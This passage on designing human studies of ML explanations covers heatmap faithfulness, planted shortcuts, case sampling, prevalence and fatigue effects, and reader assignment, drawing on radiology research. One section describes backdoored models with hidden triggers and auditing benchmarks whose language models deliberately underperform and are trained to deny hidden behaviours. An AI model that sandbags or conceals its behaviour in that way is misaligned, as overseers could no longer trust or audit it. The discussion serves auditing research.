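Running the model on edited inputs also provides evidence about why it gave an output, as cropping out the ruler did, but this evidence can mislead. If the ruler and the border of the mole would each be enough to produce "melanoma", removing only one doesn't change the output, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. An edit can also create an image unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change because of that rather than because the ruler is missing.

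### Why expert approval is not enough

An explanation can match experts' views of where a model should have found its evidence and still be wrong about what the model used, so explanations shouldn't be scored by how well they match those views. Suppose one heatmap marks the mole's uneven border and another marks the ruler. A dermatologist would prefer the heatmap of the border, and it would overlap almost perfectly with an outline she drew around the mole. But this model relies on the ruler, so the other heatmap is the accurate one.

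A study of mammograms shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. In *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* (2023), Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues had two radiologists outline the tumours of 191 women, then made heatmaps for four AI systems with Grad-CAM, a common method. Even when they cut off each heatmap at the level that gave the greatest overlap with the tumour, the median overlap was only 4% to 38%, depending on the system, where 100% would be a perfect match. The system that detected cancer best (AUC about 0.69) had the lowest overlap.

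Pertuz and colleagues conclude that the better systems use information from large areas of the breast. They may be right, but the systems could also have relied on the tumours while Grad-CAM failed to show it. In both cases, the heatmaps would overlap little with the experts' outlines. Researchers can learn about the model from this overlap only after they have established by other means that the heatmap is faithful to the model.

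### Models with known flaws

Researchers can avoid the problem by building the reason into the model themselves, most simply by planting a shortcut in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of all the children in one category, those just before puberty. The tag has nothing to do with bone age, but a model can use it to get the right answer. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

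They also checked whether each model had picked up the cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had placed in other categories, then measured how many moved to the category linked to the cue. They counted a model as flawed if more than 85% moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every category and all three cues. This test is much stronger evidence of a planted flaw than the training recipe alone, because a model may ignore a cue that researchers meant it to learn.

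A *backdoor* is a more deliberate flaw. The researchers train a model to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. They can confirm the backdoor by running the model on inputs with and without the trigger. Readers could study hundreds of ordinary inputs without seeing anything wrong, because those inputs don't contain the trigger.

With language models, researchers can also plant a general tendency, such as deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. This requires an extra precaution, because a reader can ask a language model about itself. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing tools, notes that models which readily disclose their hidden behaviour are trivial to detect and are poor stand-ins for models that conceal something. *AuditBench* therefore trained its models to resist direct questions to varying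 degrees.

Researchers can know a model most completely when it is small and they build it themselves. They can write a short program, such as one that sorts a list, and convert it into the weights of a small neural network. Because they know every step between input and output, they can score an explanation of any part of the process. With a planted shortcut, they know that the model relies on the tag but not everything else it relies on. But a network that sorts lists has little in common with the models people need explained, and readers might do well with it for reasons that don't carry over to those models.

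### Whether people find the flaws

Before involving people, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the planted cue. Their similarity score is close to 0 for random images, and anything above 0.75 counts as high. For the flawed hand models, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the cue was a tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was a blurred background.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms when the researchers gave tagged images to models that did not rely on the tags. For models that identified dog breeds, these heatmaps matched the ideal tag heatmap with scores of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the flawed models. A person could not have told from a highlighted tag whether the model relied on it.

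Two other kinds of explanation had a different weakness: they can confirm a suspected problem, but they are much less useful to someone who doesn't already suspect one. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for other concepts showed no sign of a problem. The other method ranks training images by their influence on an output. It brought up images with tags only if the user thought to start from an image with a tag.

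*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation and argues that some types may be effective even when the cue is unknown. However, both papers compare explanations from flawed and sound models, and a person checking a single model has no sound version to compare it with. People may also not notice a difference that a computer can measure.

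Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants judged models that identified dog breeds, seeing the models' outputs either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious cues. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

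| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that clearly rejected the flawed models had received a warning and seen concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective for finding flaws the user doesn't already suspect.

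The same figures look slightly better when judged by whether people rated sound models above flawed ones, which is what matters in a reader study. With outputs alone and no warning, people rated both at 4. With heatmaps or concept scores, they rated the sound models at 4 and the flawed ones at 3, so these explanations may have helped a little. The training images lowered both ratings to 3, which suggests that they only made people warier.

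Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the question, and a rating does not show whether the participant noticed the cue. A participant could give a flawed model a low rating because its heatmaps looked messy. A stricter study would also ask participants to name the flaw.

In more recent experiments, researchers plant a flaw in a language model and ask teams of people to find it without telling them what it is. According to *AuditBench*, an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in 2025 found that black-box access (sending the model inputs and reading its outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Such experiments are more realistic than asking for a single rating, because the teams choose what to investigate. But like other fault-finding tasks, they need many models to give precise results.

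### How realistic planted flaws are

Planted shortcuts resemble some that models learn without anyone planting them. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image, and a well-known model that identified wolves by the snow behind them. A planted hospital tag is a reasonable imitation of either shortcut.

The planted versions are probably cleaner, though. The tag appeared on every training image in one category, and adding it changed the output at least 85% of the time. A natural shortcut may affect only some outputs and may be mixed up with legitimate evidence. If patients on one scanner really are older and more likely to have fractures, it is hard to say how much a model should rely on signs of the scanner. Researchers also tend to plant flaws that are easy to think of, and readers may think of them too. People may therefore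 find planted flaws more easily than natural ones, so a failure to find planted flaws is more informative than a success.

A flaw that researchers design to be hidden, such as one the model is trained to deny, may be harder to catch than one a model picked up by accident. It may also be easier to catch, if the special training leaves traces that ordinary training would not. Results on such flaws are therefore a weaker guide to natural flaws and could overstate or understate how hard those are to catch.

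Adebayo and colleagues showed that their "sound" models did not depend on the tag, the stripes or the blur, but the models could have learned some other shortcut that nobody planted. A reader who discovered it would be right, but the study would count the discovery as a false alarm. Scoring radiologists against the expert vote caused the same error when they found cancers that the experts had missed.

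Researchers can reduce this problem by checking what readers report. If a reader suspects that a model identifies huskies by their collars, the researchers can edit the collars out of some photographs, add them to others and run the model again. They should test every suspicion from both conditions in the same way, and whoever decides whether a suspicion is correct shouldn't know if the reader had seen an explanation. Otherwise, readers with explanations might have more of their suspicions confirmed only because the researchers tested them more thoroughly.

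## Choosing the cases and the models

Two studies of the same explanation can reach opposite conclusions because one used more faulty outputs, or outputs that were harder to judge. The choice of outputs affects readers' behavior as well as their overall scores. Researchers who want to make general claims about an explanation method also have to choose which models to test it on.

### Three ways to sample cases

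In *consecutive sampling*, researchers take every case that meets their entry rules, in the order the cases arrive. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, calls this acceptable. The sample resembles real use, but it may contain very few faults. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 100 consecutive outputs contain about five faulty ones, and missing one of them lowers a reader's sensitivity by about 20 percentage points.

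*Enriched sampling* deliberately raises the share of faulty cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists read 500 cases, half of them cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives the rate in North American screening as three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, researchers would have to screen more than 60,000 women to collect 250 cancers.

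In *stratified sampling*, researchers divide the cases into groups and draw a set number from each, so that they have enough cases from rare but important groups to study. They can then weight each group's results by its share of cases in real use.

How much the cases vary in difficulty matters as much as the share that are faulty. Suppose 60% of a bird-naming model's errors are obvious, such as calling a swan a robin, and 40% are subtle, such as confusing two warblers. Suppose also that readers catch 95% of the obvious errors with or without an explanation, but that the explanation raises the share of subtle errors they catch from 30% to 50%.

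| Faulty cases in the study | Caught, output alone | Caught, with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obvious | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 60% obvious, as in real use | 69% | 77% | 8 points |
| All subtle | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

All three studies could have the same number of faulty cases and the same readers. A stratified study with 50 obvious and 50 subtle errors would also give the right answer, 8 points, as long as the researchers weighted the two groups 60 to 40.

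A sample that leaves out part of this range produces an error called *spectrum bias*. The FDA nevertheless encourages *stress testing*, or adding more hard cases than doctors normally see, because it shows how a device performs where help matters most and the study needs fewer cases overall. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* favoured cancers that had originally received less urgent follow-up and healthy patients with suspicious-looking spots.

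The difficulty of the sound cases is easier to overlook. If every sound output in a study is plainly right, readers will rarely flag one, and an explanation that causes false alarms in doubtful cases will look harmless.

Researchers can measure how difficult cases are by having a few people judge the outputs without explanations, but they shouldn't reuse those answers as the comparison in the main study. Some of the wrong answers will be due to chance, so if the researchers select the cases people got wrong, a second reading would probably be more accurate even with a useless explanation.

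Many radiology papers don't give enough detail to judge how researchers chose the cases. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 51 studies. In 34 of them, researchers had selected cases by some criterion beyond the disease itself, such as difficulty, but only 18 of those 34 stated how.

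### How readers behave when faults are rare

Weighting can correct for the mix of cases only if readers would behave the same way with a different mix. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this at a hospital's breast screening service. They took mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and records, and added them to the service's ordinary work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added case went to one of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case before the system revealed it.

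Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, this time with cancers making up half the cases.

| | In ordinary work (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in ordinary work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The laboratory figures leave out any case that a reader had already seen in the first phase.

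The two phases differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Not all of the radiologists took part in both phases, although the pattern was similar among the six who did. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. They also point out that the ideal experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half the women at a screening clinic had cancer, and nobody could read thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory.

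*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found a difference in the opposite direction. Nine radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read at work, this time as part of an enriched set. Overall, they had performed better in the clinic. This makes it less likely that laboratories simply improve radiologists' performance, but it also shows that the setting can matter in ways unrelated to catching more cancers.

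Prevalence may have little effect on how well readers rank cases. In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues had 14 readers judge chest images at five levels of prevalence, and the AUC didn't change significantly. A shift in the readers' thresholds could reconcile this with the mammography result. A reader who expects few cancers may demand stronger evidence before flagging a case. She will then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, but her AUC stays the same if she ranks the cases in the same order.

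The threshold explanation is probably partly right, but the evidence doesn't fully fit it. A later analysis of the same data, *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, found that readers gave higher ratings when disease was rarer. As the prevalence of lung nodules fell from 21% to 2%, the average rating rose from 15 to 20 for images without a nodule and from 53 to 58 for images with one. Equal rises leave the ranking intact, which fits the stable AUC. But if readers had become more cautious, their ratings should have fallen. Perhaps they rated each image relative to the others, so that a doubtful shadow stood out more among healthy lungs. The highest prevalence in that study was only 28%, so its stable AUC is only weak evidence about sets in which half the cases are faulty.

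The figures from Evans and colleagues also suggest that more than the threshold changed. In the simplest model of ratings, the scores for healthy and diseased cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that model, if the laboratory readers had only raised their threshold until they flagged 20% of healthy women instead of 27%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers. Radiologists missed 30% in ordinary work. With only 50 healthy women, the false-alarm rates are too uncertain for this gap to be strong evidence, but Wolfe also describes the threshold as only part of the effect, though an important one.

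People may also stop looking sooner. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, calculates how the chance of a fault changes as a search goes on. If the chance was π at the start and a reader has searched a share s of the image without finding anything, then:

chance that a fault is still there = (1 − s)π / (1 − sπ)

Suppose a reader is checking an AI-written answer for a false sentence. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of one and the first half of the answer is fine, there is still a 33% chance of one in the second half. If she starts at 5%, the chance drops to 2.6%, and she might reasonably stop. These figures assume that a false sentence is equally likely to be anywhere in the answer and that she would recognise it.

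Fanshawe applied the formula to two experiments by Reed and colleagues, in each of which 22 radiologists read 30 chest X-rays. Half the X-rays were abnormal, but the researchers sometimes told readers that the number was nine or 22. On normal X-rays, readers who expected nine abnormal ones spent about 8 to 10 seconds per image, while those who expected 22 spent 17 or 18. These times fit readers who stop once the chance of an abnormality drops to just below 20%. By this estimate, readers searched about half of each normal image when they expected nine abnormal ones and almost all of it when they expected 22. The estimate is rough because it assumes a steady pace and the same stopping point for everyone.

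A person who expects a model to be right may ignore its explanation. In an enriched study where half the outputs are wrong, readers have good reason to examine every heatmap, so the study could overstate how much an explanation helps people who use it at work.

The effect also occurs in people who aren't radiologists. Wolfe and colleagues had people without special training look for tools in artificial images with some of the clutter of baggage X-rays. Participants missed a larger share of the tools when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. The task in *You shall not pass* is closer to checking an AI model's answers, because participants had to spot identity documents that didn't match the person. They were worse at catching mismatches when mismatches were rare. Ratings on a six-point scale showed that this was mostly because their threshold for reporting a mismatch changed. Their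 ability to tell matches from mismatches changed much less.

In *Systematic review*, Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) found only three imaging studies that had tested the effect of prevalence. Researchers who study explanations could run the experiment that was impossible in the mammography clinic, because model outputs cost little and many tasks don't require doctors as readers. They could randomly assign people to sets with 5% or 50% wrong outputs, keep the setting the same, and test whether the explanation still helps the 5% group.

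### Changes during a session

Readers also change as they work through a set. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six enriched radiology studies, combining two of them into one dataset. In all four datasets with timings, readers sped up, by 9% to 23%. Changes in accuracy varied much more:

| Session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
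|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 points | +3 points (not significant) |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 50 mammograms | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 27 mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |

The CT scans scrolled at a fixed speed, so tired readers couldn't slow down. The original studies weren't designed to measure drift, and some did little to randomise the order of cases, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

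Drift was milder in real screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed decisions by 360 experts on more than a million women. As the experts assessed 200 women in a row without a break of at least 20 minutes, the share they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The experts caught the same proportion of cancers throughout. The researchers think the experts raised their threshold for recall, having at first recalled many women with only minimal signs of cancer.

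Researchers should randomize the order of cases separately for each reader. Otherwise, the subtle errors could happen to come last for everyone, when readers are working fastest. Researchers should also record the position of each case, because explanations that take effort to read may help with the first 20 outputs, but readers may have stopped reading them by the hundredth.

### When the ranking reverses

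Even if readers behaved identically in every set, the share of wrong outputs could decide which condition looks better. Suppose that readers who see only the output have a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.90. With an explanation, they have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. Their accuracy, meaning the share of all outputs they judge correctly, is:

accuracy = sensitivity × share wrong + specificity × share right

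| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy, output alone | Accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.750 |
| 40% | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 5% | 0.883 | 0.795 |

In the enriched study, the explanation appears to help, but if the model is wrong only 5% of the time, the same explanation lowers accuracy by almost nine points.

Counting missed errors and false alarms is more useful here than measuring accuracy, since a reader who accepted every output would score 0.95 at that error rate. In 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, readers with the explanation catch seven or eight more of the wrong ones but raise 95 more false alarms. The explanation is worth having only if missing an error is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

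The calculation also assumes that readers would keep the same thresholds when errors became rare, and the mammography results suggest that they wouldn't. Under the bell-curve model, the two conditions in this example have almost the same AUC (0.84 without the explanation and 0.83 with it), so the explanation has mainly made readers more willing to flag outputs. If both groups became less willing to flag when errors were rare, and raised false alarms on only 5% of sound outputs, both would catch about 40% of the errors and have an accuracy of about 0.92. The nine-point loss and the benefit of the explanation would both disappear.

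Researchers should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs in each condition. In the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, an overall score of about 74% would not have shown how much better people were at accepting right answers than at catching wrong ones. Separate figures also let someone whose model is wrong 2% of the time recalculate the overall score for that rate, although the result holds only if readers' thresholds stay the same.

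Researchers differ in what they tell readers about enrichment. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers knew that the set contained roughly equal numbers of malignant and benign cases. The researchers disclosed this because undisclosed enrichment can distort readers' thresholds. Such disclosure is uncommon. Among the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, readers knew the prevalence in two, didn't know it in 21, and may or may not have known it in the other 28. Telling readers the prevalence gives them all the same expectation from the first case, but it doesn't make them behave as they would at work.

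### Selection that favours the explanation

A few well-chosen examples can make almost any explanation method look good. If a method produces 1,000 heatmaps and only 2% happen to mark something sensible, there are still 20 impressive ones to print. A reader study that used those 20 would measure how much the method helps in its best cases.

To avoid this, researchers should finish choosing the cases before they generate any explanations. They should also keep cases where the explanation is blank or garbled, since users will get those too. The FDA similarly recommends against enriching a study based on how the device performed. Researchers testing explanations can't follow that advice fully, because they need to find cases the model got wrong, but they can choose cases without considering how the explanations turned out.

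Selecting cases by the model's confidence is less obvious and can do as much damage. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong:

| Model's confidence | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 90% or below | 2,000 | 420 | 21% |

If researchers take all the faulty cases from the second row to save time, the study will contain none of the 80 confident errors, which users are least likely to question. Taking the sound cases from the first row and the faulty ones from the second would be worse. If heatmaps tend to be fainter when the model is unsure, readers could score well by flagging every faint heatmap, and the researchers would credit the explanation for a pattern that their own choice of cases had created.

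Sampling from both rows solves the problem if the researchers weight the results by how common each kind of error is in real use. Suppose readers catch 30% of the confident errors and 60% of the others. Their sensitivity in real use would be (80 × 0.30 + 420 × 0.60)/500, or 55%. An unweighted study with 50 errors of each kind would give 45%.

The FDA warns that software and readers can become tuned to cases that researchers use repeatedly. It recommends drawing cases at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one appears, and showing developers only summary results. The same precautions make sense for studies of explanations, because a developer who knows which 50 outputs will be in the test can adjust a heatmap method until it works on those 50.

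### Models are a sample too

A radiology study of an AI system samples readers and cases but usually tests one fixed system. Testing one system is enough when the claim is only about that system. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether heatmaps help its doctors use the model it has bought needs to test only that model.

Researchers often want to make claims about many models, for example that heatmaps help people catch the errors of image classifiers. For such a claim, a study of one model has a sample size of one. Adding readers and outputs makes the result for that model more precise, but it can't show whether the result holds for other models.

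Suppose researchers test an explanation method on four models and find that it changes readers' sensitivity by +15, +10, +2 and −3 percentage points. The average gain is 6 points. Even with enough readers and cases to make each of the four figures exact, a standard 95% interval for the average across all such models would run from about −7 to +19. A team that tested only the first model would have reported a 15-point gain with apparently little uncertainty.

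Training the same model again can also change the result. Training usually starts from random numbers and presents the data in a random order, so two runs of the same training procedure produce different models. They may be equally accurate but make different mistakes or rely on different cues. This matters particularly when researchers plant a flaw in one model and compare it with a sound one, because readers may tell the two apart by an accidental difference between the runs. The study therefore needs several runs of each.

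There is some evidence that the choice of model and data makes a large difference. In the mammogram study by Pertuz and colleagues, the overlap between heatmaps and tumours varied almost tenfold across the four AI systems, and the heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested revealed some planted cues much better than others. Both results are about the heatmaps, not how people used them. In Guo and colleagues' reanalyses, people were more accurate with heatmaps when they looked for fake hotel reviews, but accuracy hardly changed with explanations when people judged product reviews. Those two experiments differed in much more than the data, so we can't tell how much of the gap the data caused. Still, differences this large make it unwise to assume that a result from one model or dataset holds for others.

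To support a claim about models in general, 20 outputs from each of ten models are usually better than 200 outputs from one. But readers get to know each model less well, so this plan suits spotting wrong outputs better than predicting what a model will do. The models should vary in whatever the claim covers, such as their design or training data, and researchers should choose them before seeing the explanations. With only two or three models, it is more honest to report each model's results separately and limit the claim to those models.

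Accuracy is one of the most important things to vary among the models. A more accurate model's errors are probably harder to spot, so an explanation that helped people catch an older model's obvious mistakes may not help them much with the rare, plausible mistakes of its successor.

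## Assigning readers and cases to conditions

After choosing the outputs, researchers must decide who will judge which ones and what each person will see. In radiology studies, every reader usually judges every scan in every condition. This design often fails in studies of explanations, because someone who has seen 50 explanations of a model will still know what she learned from them when she judges its outputs without explanations.

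### Who the readers are

A reader study's result applies to people similar to the readers who took part. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a claim about readers in general. If a study has fewer than four, they advise limiting the claim to those readers.

Readers' experience matters even within one profession. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* (2023), Sun, Wang and colleagues recruited 16 radiologists with one to five years' experience of reading prostate scans. Half of them had read fewer than 50 such scans. The results may not hold for specialists, since Twilt and colleagues found that less experienced readers gained more from AI. Across the 34 studies of AI assistance that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, readers averaged nine years of experience,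 excluding the residents and students in seven of the studies.

Studies of explanations draw on three main groups of readers. Experts such as doctors are the right readers for a tool that doctors will use, but they are scarce and expensive. Machine-learning practitioners suit fault-finding tasks because they look for faults in their own work, but they know far more than most users about how models go wrong. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are much cheaper. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 of them at $1.40 each for five to eight minutes' work. Crowd workers can stand in for the public on tasks that anyone can do, but even a large sample of them can't show how a dermatologist uses a heatmap of a mole.

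Crowd workers aren't a random sample of the public. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had crowd workers in the United States learn chess tactics from a computer assistant. About 98% of them identified as white, and most had a degree. They also rated their own chess skill, but the researchers found no sign that these ratings matched performance.

A short test is a better filter. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), people had to interpret four unambiguous heatmaps correctly before they could start the 60 main trials. This limits the study to people who can read heatmaps, which is reasonable if real users will get training. But researchers should give everyone the test before assigning conditions. If only the explanation group had to pass it, that group would be more attentive than the others.

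The groups also need equal practice. Sun and colleagues gave each radiologist five practice cases from outside the study, two with AI and three without. If an explanation group gets ten practice outputs, the output-only group should get the same ten, because people learn about a model just by seeing its outputs. Payment also affects effort. In a pilot of the chess study, workers earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without errors, and they became careless after making a mistake. Shymanski and colleagues then changed the rules so that each mistake cost 20% of a puzzle's bonus.

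### Language models as substitute readers

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge explanations. The models match people's ratings well on some criteria and badly on others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared two language models with two people who scored explanations of circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.86 and 0.75 for two scores of the finished explanations, but only 0.48 for whether the plan for checking an explanation was sound. The two people also agreed less with each other about the plans.

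*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had 12 people rate 24 explanations of software failures. Language models' ratings largely matched theirs on whether an explanation identified the cause and pointed to a fix, but matched less well on whether it was brief enough. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found that language models rated two kinds of explanation above no explanation, but that their ratings differed significantly from people's on most measures. It concluded that the models could not yet replace human judges.

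Most of this evidence concerns ratings. A substitute reader has to do the task as a person would, including making the same mistakes, and there is much less evidence that models can do this. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as readers in five experiments on forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one, the researchers corrupted the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. The models flagged 30% of these forecasts when they came without a written explanation and 15% when they came with one. People might be misled in the same way, but no people took part, and Lukassen and colleagues call human studies "the necessary next step". Both models are far behind those of late 2026. A stronger model might use the explanations better, but it wouldn't necessarily behave more like a person.

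The five experiments produced 2,730 judgments, but from only two readers. If the share of errors people catch varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average of 20 people has a standard error of about two points from this variation alone. Running one language model 1,000 times on the same cases can measure that model's score very precisely, but not how much readers differ.

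Asking the model to play 20 different people would add variation, but it might not match the variation among real people. Using 20 different models would be better, though they may still be too alike. In the study of software failures, the language models were almost unanimous on criteria where people disagreed more. Language models are therefore most useful in pilots, where they can help researchers find ambiguous instructions or explanations that give the answer away.

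### Who reads what

Hillis and Schartz describe five ways to divide the reading. The table shows each with four readers and 40 cases. "O" means the reader sees the output alone, "E" means the reader sees it with an explanation, and "O+E" means the reader judges the case once each way.

| Scheme | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Judgments per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 1–40: O+E | 1–40: O+E | 1–40: O+E | 1–40: O+E | 80 |
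| Readers nested in condition | 1–40: O | 1–40: O | 1–40: E | 1–40: E | 40 |
| Cases nested in condition | 1–20: O, 21–40: E | 1–20: O, 21–40: E | 1–20: O, 21–40: E | 1–20: O, 21–40: E | 40 |
| Cases nested in reader | 1–10: O+E | 11–20: O+E | 21–30: O+E | 31–40: O+E | 20 |
| Mixed split-plot | 1–20: O+E | 1–20: O+E | 21–40: O+E | 21–40: O+E | 40 |

In the most common design, called fully crossed, every reader judges every case in both conditions, so a lenient reader or a hard case affects both conditions equally. Radiologists assign each reader to only one condition (nesting readers in condition) when each has trained on only one of the two techniques. They assign each case to only one condition (nesting cases in condition) when a patient can't safely have both scans.

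Nesting cases in readers spreads the work. Sun and colleagues divided 480 scans among their 16 radiologists, so each read only 30. But researchers then have to establish the truth for many more cases. The mixed split-plot design is a compromise in which each small group of readers shares a set of cases. In studies of model outputs, nesting is attractive when running the model gives the right answer, because extra cases then take almost no work, but not when each answer needs a biopsy.

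If readers judge each case twice, researchers also have to choose the order. The usual solution is a two-session *crossover*, which Twilt and colleagues used:

| | Cases 1–20 | Cases 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| First session | Output alone | With explanation |
| Second session | With explanation | Output alone |

Hanaoka, Nomura and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative abnormal lesion emphasization validated by nine radiologists*, used this plan to test software that exaggerates anything abnormal in a chest X-ray. Nine radiologists read 1,000 X-rays, half in their original form and half enhanced, and two weeks later they read the other version of each. Each condition came first for half of the X-rays, so neither gained an advantage from the radiologists' practice.

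### Reading the same case twice

The studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed show what radiologists do in practice. The median study had 5.5 readers and 159.5 cases, and six of the 34 did not show every case to every reader. The review's table of studies gives these gaps between the two readings:

| Gap between readings | Studies |
|---|---|
| Two to six hours | 1 |
| One to two weeks | 3 |
| About a month | 16 |
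| Six weeks to six months | 5 |
| None, because readers revised their first answer at once | 4 |
| No gap listed, with cases assigned at random instead | 1 |
| Not reported | 4 |

The four studies without a gap used *sequential reading*, in which the reader judges the scan alone, then sees the AI system's output and can change the answer. Sequential reading takes only one session and shows which answers changed. It suits software that doctors are meant to consult after forming their own opinion. But the aided answer always comes second, so it benefits from a second look. Readers may also stick to an answer they have already given, or put less effort into the first answer because they know they will see the AI system's output.

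In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found little difference between the two approaches when crowd workers guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Workers who saw a model's guess from the start were wrong by an average of 8.4 years, and those who guessed first and then saw the model's guess were wrong by 8.5. Different people did the task each way, which avoids the problem of repeated readings. However, the experiment tested the timing of a prediction, and the result may not apply to explanations, which take more effort to absorb.

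How readers combine an aid with the original can matter more. Hanaoka and colleagues also tested software that removes the ribs from chest X-rays. Earlier studies had found that such software helped radiologists who viewed its images after the originals. In this study, the radiologists saw only the altered images, and all nine caught fewer abnormalities. The earlier studies used different software, so the way of reading may not fully explain the different results. Still, laying a heatmap over a photograph could produce a different result from placing it alongside.

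Like counterfactual simulation, a sequential study of explanations needs a control group that gets a second attempt without an explanation. But even with this control, a reader who reaches the tenth case has already seen nine explanations, so her first rating of that case is no longer the judgment of someone who has seen only outputs.

### Why a washout is not enough

A radiologist who has forgotten a scan after a washout period can read it again almost as if it were new, and reading it with AI the first time probably taught her little about what cancer looks like. But an explanation may be useful precisely because it teaches the reader something that lasts beyond the washout.

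Suppose a bird-naming model calls any white bird near water a gull, and the heatmaps keep highlighting the water. After a dozen of them, a reader works out the pattern. Four weeks later, she has forgotten every photograph but still distrusts the word "gull" whenever she sees water. Suppose also that readers catch these shares of the model's errors:

| What the reader has learned | Explanation on screen | Errors caught |
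|---|---|---|
| Nothing from explanations | No | 50% |
| The pattern, from earlier explanations | No | 62% |
| The pattern, from earlier explanations | Yes | 65% |

The benefit of explanations is 15 points when people who have learned from them and still see them are compared with people who never see them. Among readers who have already learned the pattern, the benefit of seeing explanations is only 3 points. A crossover would give a figure in between, because readers learn the pattern partway through the first session. The larger figure applies when deciding whether to provide explanations at all, and the smaller one when deciding whether experienced users still need them.

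Carry-over can also make an explanation look better than it is. If everyone judges the outputs alone first and with explanations second, the second set of scores includes the effect of practice. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had people choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their state pension. Participants who never saw an explanation still reduced their average error from 3.23 years in the practice round to 2.87 in the test, perhaps because they saw the right answer after each practice question. The test questions may also have been easier. In a study with a fixed order, researchers could have mistaken this 11% improvement for the effect of an explanation.

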